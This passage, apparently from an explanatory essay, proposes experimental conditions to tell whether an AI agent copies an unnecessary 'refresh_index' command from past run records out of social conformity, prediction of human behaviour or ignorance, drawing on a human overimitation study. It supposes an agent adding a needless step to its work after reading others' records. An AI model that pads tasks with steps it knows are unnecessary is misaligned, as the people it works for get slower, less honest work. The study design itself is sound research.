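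Even if the agent behaved like a child in every condition, that wouldn't prove it had a child's motives. Models learn from a lot of human writing, which includes many descriptions of people following one another, so a model could reproduce the human pattern by predicting what a person would do. A further condition would present the same records as the output of an automatic program, with no other agents involved. If the agent copied just as much, a wish to fit in with other agents could not be the main reason.

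Another condition would let the agent do the task by itself before it saw the past runs. Samiei and colleagues found that when the machine needed all the causes, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who watched the same tests. An agent that had already published a total without refresh_index would know that the command was unnecessary, so if it started running the command after reading the records, ignorance could not explain the copying.
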